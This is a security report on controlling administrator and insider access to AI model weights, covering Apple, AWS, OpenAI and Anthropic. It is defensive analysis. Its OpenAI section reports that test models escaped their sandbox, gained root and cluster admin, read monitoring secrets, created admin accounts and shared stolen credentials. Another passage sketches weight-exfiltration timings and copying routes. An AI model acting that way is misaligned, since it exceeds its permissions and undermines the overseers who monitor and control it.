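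The load balancers and other machines between the phone and the node can't decrypt the request, so root access to one of them does little to help an administrator read it. The Secure Enclave also prevents anyone from copying the node's decryption keys.

If an administrator started a node with an image that included a shell, the node's measurements wouldn't match any release in the log, and phones wouldn't send it any data. The check runs on devices that the data centre's administrators don't control, whereas a company's own staff usually run its approval service and session recorder.

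An AI company could apply the same check to its weights. It would store them encrypted, and a separate key service, taking the place of the phone, would release the decryption key only to nodes with approved measurements. However, whoever administers the key service could add an unsafe image to the approved list. The company would need to assign this job to someone other than the cluster's administrators and require two people to approve each change to the list.

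### Repairing a node without logging in

Administrators can repair most faults without seeing what a node is processing. *Operations and Failure Handling*, part of NVIDIA's guidance on confidential AI services, lists what operators need, including signals about capacity, failures, GPU health and attestation. They don't need prompts, responses, weights or keys. NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of debugging output, while the platform operator decides whether to collect that output.

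Restarting a node is one of the three main ways staff can fix it without a shell. A restart brings back the same signed software with an empty data volume. The Secure Enclave generates new encryption keys at every restart and doesn't keep the old ones, so nobody can read what the node stored before.

If the fault is in the software, engineers have to reproduce it elsewhere, preferably with artificial data, and ship a corrected release. Phones won't use the new release until it is in the log. This process is slower than editing a file on the broken machine, and some bugs appear only under real traffic. A restart also destroys evidence that might have explained the fault.

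If a node's hardware is faulty, technicians have to take the node out of service. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution at the factory before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The node gets the certificate that phones require only after these checks. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process.

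### The cloud provider's administrators

An AI company that rents its servers has a second group of administrators, the cloud provider's staff. They maintain the hosts, the physical machines that run customers' virtual machines. Someone with root on an ordinary host can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, including any model weights. The AI company's bastions and approval rules don't apply to the provider's staff, and the company can't vet them or reduce their number.

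AWS addresses this with Nitro, the system underlying its EC2 rental service. In a statement in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS says it eliminated any mechanism for its staff to access customer data on Nitro, and that this was unique when the system launched in 2017. Staff operate the hosts through a limited set of administrative APIs, which authenticate each user and log each request. This resembles Google's safe proxies, except that the protected data belongs to another company.

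AWS hired NCC Group to review these claims. According to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, the review took place in the last quarter of 2022 and covered Nitro's architecture, focusing on specific claims about the security of its APIs. AWS reports that NCC Group found "no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims, which included these three:

- AWS employees have no way to log in to a host.
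- No administrative API can access customer content on a host.
- AWS employees have no way to access customer content on a host's own storage or on encrypted EBS volumes, the virtual disks that AWS rents out.

An architecture review examines how a system is designed to work, so it can't show that every production host matches the design or that the design hasn't changed since 2022. Customers who rely on these claims should check that their service terms contain the same promises, which would give them a legal remedy if AWS broke one.

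Nitro does nothing about the customer's own administrators. Sharp, for example, needed no access to the hosts to steal Ubiquiti's data from AWS.

### Removing access or asking the customer

Unlike Nitro, Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse a Microsoft engineer's request for access to their data when solving a support problem requires it. Customers can therefore still get hands-on help with faults that appear only with real data.

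However, approval leaves the means of access in place. An intruder in the provider's systems might bypass the approval step, much as the intruders at BeyondTrust overrode that service's security. An outsider who has taken over the customer's administrator account could approve an accomplice's request. Even an honest approver may be unable to tell whether the provider's engineer needs the access.

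| Arrangement | What the cloud provider's staff can do | What the company's own administrators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host | Log in to the host and read the memory of virtual machines | Anything root allows on the rented server |
| Customer approval | Reach the data after the customer agrees, or by defeating the approval system | Anything root allows on the rented server |
| Nitro | Use administrative APIs that don't expose customer content | Anything root allows on the rented server |
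| Signed image with no shell, checked by attestation | Restart or replace the machine | Restart or replace the machine, unless they can change the image or the list of approved images |

For model weights, removing administrator access is safer than requiring approval for it. Approval makes more sense for data that a company could show a few outsiders without much harm, such as a test server's error logs.

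### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Apple would run some of its largest models on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. This could have made Google's staff a second group of administrators for PCC.

Intel TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the host's administrators from reading it. Apple decided not to rely on this kind of confidential computing alone, because someone with privileged access to the host might still learn secrets through a side channel, such as the time an operation takes. Apple's ban on administrator access and its promise to publish software therefore cover the host as well as the virtual machine. Google Cloud says it and Apple developed an open-source host stack for PCC that outsiders can inspect. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

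Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, which are hardware whose built-in keys are used to verify everything else on the machine. These roots of trust must be made by independent vendors. This works like multi-party approval for hardware, because corrupting one vendor isn't enough to forge an attestation.

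But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the move also increases the number of vendors, firmware programs and supply chains that users must trust. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each vendor, independently of the others. If forging an attestation requires compromising two particular vendors, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of success. If five vendors supply parts that could each leak data alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5%. Apple's two roots of trust protect against forged attestations, but not necessarily against a leak through a single compromised vendor.

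Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during a preview in the summer of 2026. In a keynote that June, its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems from Level 0 to Level 3. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes the levels:

- Level 0 relies largely on company policy.
- Level 1 adds closed inference environments that outsiders can audit.
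- Level 2 adds public verification of the software and anonymous logins.
- Level 3 adds defences against side channels and hardware tampering.

The scale closely follows Apple's own design, so it suits companies that mainly want to protect users' privacy. A company concerned about protecting its model weights would benefit a lot from Levels 1 and 3, but anonymous logins wouldn't help protect them and could make a suspicious user harder to trace.

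### The people who sign the software

Removing the shell moves power from the people who run the servers to the people who build and sign the software. A malicious engineer who got a hidden command into a release could reach every node that installed it. Phones would accept those nodes, because the release would be in the log. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that, in general, attestation can certify exactly which program is running but not whether it obeys a security policy.

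The company therefore needs checks like Google's on Borg, with at least two people to review each change and two to approve each release.

A public log makes some abuse harder to hide. An insider at Apple can't give one node a special image and still have phones use that node unless the image's measurements appear in the log. But outsiders may have to wait to examine the software behind an entry, because Apple promises to publish it within 90 days or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A malicious release could copy a model's weights on its first day, before an outside researcher looked at it.

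For an AI company, the important review therefore happens before the key service accepts a new image. The log would mainly help investigators afterwards. A company that doesn't want to publish its inference software could give the log and the images to an outside auditor. The auditor could test the software with demonstration models, as Apple's research tools let outsiders do, so the company wouldn't have to share its weights.

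### What outside researchers found

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined how well outsiders can check Apple's claims. Apple has published only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild it to produce the same files Apple ships. The shipped programs also lack symbols, the names that help readers follow what each part does. Researchers can confirm that a node runs the published program, but finding out what the program does takes much more work.

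The researchers also sent altered login tokens to Apple's live servers. In the published code, a node checks the signature on a token that proves the user's device may use PCC. The live servers accepted this token even after the researchers replaced its signature with zeros. A second token, meant for a single request, worked two to five times. An attacker would still have needed a valid single-use token, so the flaws didn't open PCC to everyone.

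Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the signature check existed but didn't seem to be switched on. If a setting controlled the check, reading the code alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. An AI company should therefore include a server's settings in both its review and its attestation.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that was closer to an administrator's break-in. The bug was in the program that sets up a PCC node as it starts, which ran before the node's normal protections had started. An attacker who could supply the node's configuration could write files as root and send the node's telemetry (operating data) to their own server.

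Apple's description of the flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* refers to an attacker "in a privileged network position". A malicious data-centre administrator might well be in that position, and would not have needed a shell to exploit the flaw. A company that removes shells therefore has to protect the systems that configure and start its servers as carefully as the servers themselves.

The case also supports Apple's decision to let outsiders inspect PCC. The researcher found the bug with Apple's free testing environment and received $150,000. Apple had listed a fixed release by 18 May, more than two months before Sentry published the details. When Apple launched its bounty programme, the maximum reward for a PCC flaw was $1 million. A state that wanted an AI company's weights might offer more, so some people who find such flaws may not report them.

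### Attackers who can touch the hardware

In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD confidential computing systems, including attestation keys. An attacker with an attestation key could make an unsafe machine pass for a safe one. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside the threats their products address.

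A malicious technician at a cloud provider may have the access this attack requires. Apple's ledger and second root of trust should make a forged attestation harder to use, but they don't stop someone from reading the memory of a genuine node.

Apple assumed from the start that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a running node. It tries to limit the damage by hiding who sent each request and encrypting the request to only a few nodes. Suppose PCC had 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request to 50 of them. One compromised node could then decrypt about 0.5% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

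This doesn't work for model weights, because every node that serves a model holds the same ones. An attacker who breaks into one node gets all the weights if the model fits on that node. If the model is spread over ten nodes, as in the Korean training job, the attacker has to break into one node for each part. An AI company therefore has to protect every node physically and can't rely on the size of its fleet.

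Attestation normally identifies the hardware and software but not the building, so a thief could run a genuine processor in their own workshop and tamper with it unseen. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. This would guard against tampering elsewhere, but not by a dishonest technician at that site.

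### Why frozen images suit inference better than research

An inference server can run the same program for days or weeks, so a company has time to review each release, but researchers who train models may change their code every hour. If 200 researchers each start five modified jobs a day and each change takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 167 hours of review a day, or 21 full-time reviewers.

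The company could instead sign only the operating system and let it run unreviewed research code. Attestation would then confirm that the operating system was genuine but give no assurance about the code using the weights.

Other parts of Apple's design conflict with training. PCC nodes can't compile code while running, but common training tools compile code for the GPU when a job starts. PCC nodes also erase their stored data at every restart, which would destroy any checkpoints saved on them. Debugging is harder too, because no one can see the weights on a PCC node. Meta's engineers identified a faulty server by examining 32 individual parameters, which they couldn't do on such a node.

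Long production training runs fall between experiments and inference in how well they suit servers with no administrator shell. Their code changes less often than experimental code, and the signed image could include a few reviewed tools for finding numerical errors. Inference servers are the best place to start. A popular model may run on thousands of them, often in rented data centres, and the engineers who maintain them rarely have a good reason to look at the weights.

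## OpenAI's time-limited grants for its research clusters

OpenAI can't close its research clusters to people as completely as Apple closed PCC, because researchers often change their code and sometimes need to look at the weights. Its AccessManager service instead gives people permissions that expire, much like Google's access on demand. OpenAI described the design in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Two years later, some of OpenAI's AI models gained administrator access that nobody had given them, and the company began changing its research environments.

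### The 2024 design

The clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Kubernetes assigned work to the machines. Staff logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which can require extra verification if a login looks risky. Within Kubernetes, OpenAI attached permissions to roles and gave people and programs only the roles they needed. Admission policies limited the privileges of each new container. This closes one of the routes to root that the Kubernetes project warns about, provided no administrator acting alone can loosen the policies.

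OpenAI partly dealt with that risk by keeping its infrastructure settings as code. Merging a change into the branch that deployed them required multi-party approval. An automated system enforced the expected settings whenever the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day. An unauthorised manual change might therefore have lasted only a few hours, although that could be long enough to steal a checkpoint.

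The network blocked outgoing traffic except to a short list of internet destinations. An engineer who had properly obtained a checkpoint would still have had trouble sending it to a private server, unless one of the listed destinations accepted uploads.

### One request from search to expiry

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a saved checkpoint won't load. Under the 2024 design, the request would go like this:

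1. The engineer searches AccessManager for the storage that holds the checkpoint.
2. GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, suggests roles that would give access to it.
3. The engineer chooses a role and requests it. AccessManager looks up the policy for that role and sends the request to the approvers it names.
4. Because the storage contains model weights, the policy requires multi-party approval.
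5. If the approvers agree, the engineer can open the storage over a private connection, and Azure checks the engineer's identity and permission.
6. The grant expires after a set period unless the engineer renews it.

GPT-4's suggestions address a common cause of excessive access. An engineer who doesn't know which role gives access to one storage account may ask for a broad role that covers all of them, and a busy approver may agree. GPT-4 can't grant access, and OpenAI relies on the engineer and the approvers to notice a wrong suggestion. They will probably catch an overly narrow role more often than an overly broad one, because only the narrow one stops the engineer from working.

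OpenAI didn't say how long a grant lasts. If an engineer needs access for a two-hour repair, a 30-day grant leaves it open for another 718 hours, compared with six for an eight-hour grant. OpenAI also didn't say whether renewing a grant requires new approval. If it doesn't, an engineer can keep renewing the grant indefinitely, which turns it into standing access.

A malicious engineer can copy a checkpoint before the grant expires, so the approvers and the network restrictions have to prevent this. Anthropic has a comparable two-party rule for its model weights.

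The post describes multi-party approval for access to weight storage and for changes to deployment code, but it doesn't say whether an administrator needs that approval to become root on a node running a model. Root access on such a node can expose the decrypted weights without a request for storage access. OpenAI also allowed exceptions "with appropriate compensating controls", because research sometimes requires rapid infrastructure changes.

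### What OpenAI's models reached in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they also gained root access on at least one production node and administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster.

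On 19 July, AI agents in other test runs became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. They also read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the service where OpenAI stored them. Some of these secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and the agents read the secrets at 14:43. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. On-call staff had already investigated suspicious activity on 27 June and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found an unauthorised administrator account, but the cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had significant gaps in monitoring and governance. But the monitoring did produce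 useful alerts, so the slow response looks like at least as big a problem.

### Which credentials lasted too long

OpenAI's report gives the lifetime of only one kind of credential, a set of access tokens valid for a year. Several others lasted long enough to be useful to the agents.

| Credential | How long it worked | What the companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by many research programs | Lifetime not stated | OpenAI removed it from new programs on 5 and 6 July |
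| Tokens for an internal software service | One year | OpenAI later removed the service from the test environment |
| Key that signed administrator tokens for the same service | Apparently still valid on 19 July, six days after agents stole it | OpenAI began rebuilding the cluster |
| 22 administrator accounts that the models had created | Until someone removed them | OpenAI removed them on 20 July |
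| Hugging Face users' tokens, already exposed on the internet | Lifetime not stated, but still valid when agents found them | Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials |

The signing key was more dangerous than the year-long tokens, which the agents failed to turn into administrator access. Like the private key of an SSH certificate authority, the signing key let whoever held it make new credentials.

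AccessManager's approval rule would not have helped much either, because it applies when somebody asks for a grant, and these credentials already belonged to programs or came from a stolen key. A company can put a time limit on every engineer's access and still have a lot of standing access in its software.

As with a shared root account, the shared credential's name in a log also didn't identify who had used it. Giving each program its own credential would make an investigation easier and let the company cut off one program without stopping the others.

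After a theft, replacing all 956 stored secrets would also take about 159 hours if each took ten minutes. Credentials that expire within an hour and renew automatically would mostly need no manual replacement, as long as the intruder could no longer request new ones.

OpenAI moved the weights of the affected research models to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find in their original locations and began changing the weights' encryption keys. Removing spare copies helps because each copy needs its own access rules, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run.

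According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

### Stricter research environments

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described the changes the company had made so far. After the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

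OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. It also redesigned the network so that breaking into one program or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The same risk applies to human administrators' access, because the 2024 list of permitted destinations offered little protection if a permitted service could pass data on. According to the incident report, programs also must not be able to change their own network limits.

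In its August post, OpenAI said it had reconfigured the environment to "reduce standing privileges", but didn't specify whose privileges it had reduced or by how much. The strictest rules applied to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model in development that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delay.

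OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what models do with their tools, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. The incident report estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

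An hour's delay would be acceptable for an attack that takes days to develop, but an agent that already had access to the weights could finish copying them within the hour. The limits on access and outgoing data therefore have to work without intervention by the monitoring staff.

### AI agents as privileged users

OpenAI had plans for more precise permissions before the incident. In a job advert online by June 2026, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, OpenAI sought someone to "replace broad standing privilege" and make break-glass access exceptional. This suggests that OpenAI still had broad standing privileges two years after it described AccessManager. The advert gives no results for this work.

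The new manager would also extend AccessManager to AI agents. Agents would get permission for particular actions for a limited time. They would not share credentials, and the company could attribute every action. For example, an agent that restarts failed training jobs could get permission to restart one job for ten minutes, and the log would name both the agent and the engineer who assigned the task.

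People can't approve every request like this. If 1,000 agents each asked for 20 permissions a day and a person took a minute to consider each request, the approvals would take about 333 hours a day, or the full working time of 42 people. OpenAI's advert accordingly proposes making routine access automatic. People could still decide requests to read weights or change access rules, which are rarer.

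One agent's approval of another agent's request shouldn't count as approval by a second person. If both agents run the same model, they may make the same mistake or follow the same planted instruction. In the July incident, agents in separate test runs also shared stolen credentials with one another, although OpenAI hadn't intended them to communicate.

An agent can also increase what a thief gains from an employee's account. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code repository, which gave the researchers access to it too. The whole attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers proposed one harmless code change and stopped without reading the source code.

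Multi-party approval for merging code can stop an intruder from deploying a change through a stolen account, but it doesn't stop them from reading what the account can access. If the employee's agent had been able to read only the folders it needed for its current task, the account would have been much less useful to an intruder.

### Years of warnings about wide internal access

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had worried about this kind of broad access for years and had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five people familiar with the company's practices.

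OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

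Both accounts could be true, since the employees' complaints were mainly about code and documents. But OpenAI also promised in its 2024 post to protect "algorithmic secrets", which would include the training methods that such code can reveal. A thief might also learn from the code which services hold the weights and how the company protects them. So keeping weights out of the main repository is necessary but not enough.

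Reuters' sources said that some staff thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that months before the July incident, two employees emailed executives about the security of the company's AI models. Executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time.

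This kind of pressure could weaken AccessManager without any change to its code. Managers could approve more exceptions or longer grants, and approvers might hesitate to delay an important project. OpenAI has since assigned more people to security. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work in August.

### The recording device in the conference room

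On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a hidden audio recorder. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. The engineer, who had no authority to use the room, is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations. No court has ruled on the charge.

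KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the engineer was free on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked a judge to revoke the release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

Prosecutors also allege that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). According to a court filing described by Reuters, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

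If the allegations are true, access controls could have helped with only some of these actions. AccessManager couldn't have prevented the recording, because conversations in a room don't pass through it. A locked door with a badge reader might have prevented it, and regular searches of the room could have found the recorder. OpenAI did have security camera footage of the engineer near the room on several dates, which the engineer apparently couldn't erase.

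Blocking file-sharing websites on company computers could have stopped the uploads but not the photographs, so the company would also have needed to limit who could open the files. The AI search tool should show employees only the documents they already have permission to read. Even then, it can help a malicious employee find material quickly, so a log of searches would be useful to investigators.

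Researchers in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) argue that the case shows a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. This conclusion is reasonable for documents, but model weights are harder to take with a camera. A terabyte of weights displayed as text would fill about two trillion characters. Photographing them at 5,000 characters per photograph and one photograph per second would take nearly 13 years.

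### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's 2024 post is more detailed than most companies' descriptions of their internal access systems. It lets outsiders see which protections the company considered important and look for gaps, such as the missing rule for root access on a node. Outsiders still can't tell how well the system works, because OpenAI hasn't published how many people can reach the weights, how long their grants last, how often approvers refuse a request or how many exceptions are in force.

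OpenAI said in 2024 that a leading security consultancy had tested its research environment, but it didn't name the firm or publish the results. It also withheld details of how it detects intruders, which is sensible because attackers could use them. After the July incident, it hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say that any of these organisations examined AccessManager's approvals.

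OpenAI could publish some figures without helping an attacker much. Outsiders could compare a rough count of the people who can copy complete weights with RAND's proposed limit of 20. The typical length of a grant and the yearly number of emergency uses would show whether standing access was shrinking. A refusal rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean careless approvers or well-prepared requests.

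An outside auditor could settle that question by having staff submit improper requests without warning the approvers. If the approvers refused all 50 requests in a random sample, the auditor could be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than about 6% of similar requests. The auditor could publish that result without revealing who the approvers were or which storage they protected.

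## Anthropic's two-party control over model weights

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also requires a second person's approval before an employee can access model weights. Its published list of the attackers it is trying to stop does not include malicious administrators.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how a request works:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
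2. The employee gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves that particular request.
4. The access ends automatically after a limited time.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account needs the employee's key and a colleague's approval. A malicious employee already has the key, so the protection depends on the colleague, who may approve out of habit. Anthropic hasn't said how long a grant lasts, who may approve one or whether employees can choose their own approvers.

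As at Google, an engineer who could deploy unreviewed code could gain access without requesting it. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and it requires engineers to sign their changes cryptographically.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that people have already approved. This saves time, but a malicious engineer could get a harmless change approved and then hide something in an update. For code that handles the weights, a person should review the updates too.

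### From a proposal to a working system

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compared two-party control to a vault that two people must open with separate keys. The company wanted to apply it to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy its most advanced models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems, so staff would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even small AI companies could do this, and suggested that governments could make it a condition of their contracts.

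In October 2024 Anthropic published a more detailed but non-binding plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic 2026). Each grant would include only the permissions the task required, and the employee would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights to detect anyone who tried to open them.

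The approval system was running by May 2025. The published rule is narrower than the 2023 proposal because it mentions only access to weights. Anthropic may also require a second person's approval for other systems. If it doesn't, an administrator who runs the network or the log store could weaken the protection without requesting access to the weights.

### Why a one-hour grant doesn't prevent theft

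Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It considers this measure more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which are common at security-conscious companies. The weights are so large that stealing them requires sending out an unusual amount of data, which security systems can notice and block.

Anthropic hasn't published its bandwidth limits, but they affect how much of a model a malicious employee could steal during a temporary access grant. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them out at 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes, so a one-hour grant would allow time to do it twice. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take about 44 hours, and an hour would be enough for only about 2% of the weights.

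A thief may not need to take all two trillion bytes. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits cuts a model's size by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality. RAND advises planning for a tenfold reduction. Companies also have smaller models, which are quicker to steal.

| What the thief takes | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second | One-hour grants needed at 100 megabits a second |
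|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2,000 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 45 |
| Weights compressed to a quarter, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 12 |
| Weights compressed to a tenth, 200 gigabytes | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 5 |
| A small model, 40 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 1 |

The last column shows why approval and bandwidth limits work better together. A thief who can send data out only during a grant has to keep requesting new ones, and each request may make a colleague suspicious. If each request independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a thief who needs 45 grants has about a 90% chance of arousing suspicion at least once, compared with 23% for five grants and 5% for one. These chances would be lower if colleagues approved requests out of habit.

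The thief could avoid most of these requests by copying the weights to another machine inside the secure environment. Internal networks are much faster than the outgoing limit, so one short grant might be enough to make the copy. A program on the other machine could then send the copy out over the next 44 hours, after the grant had expired. To prevent this, the company has to control where people store weights, search for unauthorised copies and stop any programs still running when a grant expires. Anthropic's security measures include restrictions on storage locations.

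### How low the limit has to be

The limit should be low enough that the company can detect and stop a theft before the thief has a useful copy. The highest safe rate is the size of the smallest useful copy divided by the time the company needs to do this. For a 200-gigabyte copy, the rate is about 18.5 megabits a second if the company needs one day, and about 1.3 megabits a second if it needs two weeks. The limit has to apply to the whole environment, as with the metrics that Apple's nodes send out.

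Rates this low may be hard to achieve on servers that answer customers' questions. If a cluster generated each second a million tokens, which are short pieces of text of about four bytes, the answers alone would take up 32 megabits a second, more than the limit for one-day detection. A thief could try to hide weights in this traffic, so the company would also have to check that it contained only ordinary answers.

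The company must also sometimes send complete weights to new data centres. This requires an exception to the limit, and an administrator who controls the exception could misuse it.

Anthropic called its first limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected eventually to make them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced Anthropic to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. It also said it might one day have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection.

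### The administrators Anthropic left out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2025 the company activated the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its new model Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

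Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised a high level of protection against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, among others. A footnote limited the promise about employees to "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or can request temporary access.

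The labels "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" describe a person's access, not their skill. A skilled hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while a cluster administrator who copies a file to a private server is a sophisticated one. The people who use two-party control are therefore sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. The control may still stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

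Whether the policy covers a theft can depend on who is using the administrator's account:

| Who uses the account | Does ASL-3 cover the theft? |
|---|---|
| A criminal who has taken it over | Yes |
| A state programme using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| A state programme that specifically targets Anthropic | No |
| The administrator, acting alone | No |
| The administrator, working for a state | No |

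Compromised administrators are therefore partly covered, while malicious ones aren't covered at all. This makes some sense, because security keys work much better against outsiders than against insiders.

But criminals often break in by taking over the account or computer of someone who already has access. Their malware can then wait for an approved session, as it could with Google's access on demand. For the rest of that session, Anthropic faces much the same problem as with a malicious administrator. Anthropic would find it difficult to promise good protection against these criminals without also building good defences against insiders.

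### Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion

Earlier versions of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a separate reason for each of the two dangers that require ASL-3 security.

The first danger is that a model could help many people make weapons. Anthropic argued that this would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards. It judged that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much.

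This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because a single employee could then give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic can't withdraw weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it.

The second danger is that AI systems could automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company mainly worried that the AI might sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Theft therefore mattered less to Anthropic's assessment, but an administrator who can copy weights may also be able to alter them or switch off the systems that monitor the AI.

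Neither argument concerns the commercial or military value of the weights. A company that wants to keep them from competitors or foreign governments has a much stronger reason to protect them from its own administrators. Anthropic did say when it activated ASL-3 that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on partners' systems. In May 2025 Anthropic said partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, multi-party code review and an approval process for deploying models. But Anthropic's own approval system can't stop a provider's technician whose access doesn't go through it.

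Critics argued in an online debate that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic's policy was to protect against corporate espionage teams, and each of these providers also develops AI models that compete with Claude. The critics said that an espionage team at one of the providers, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the servers, alter the entry records and extract the weights. They didn't consider this likely, but the policy made no exception for unlikely attacks.

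One of Anthropic's security leaders replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections on cloud systems just as it did elsewhere, and had made no exceptions for particular partners. Another employee said the attack was outside the policy's scope because people at a partner company could also be insiders, citing a US government definition of insider threats that isn't limited to a company's own staff.

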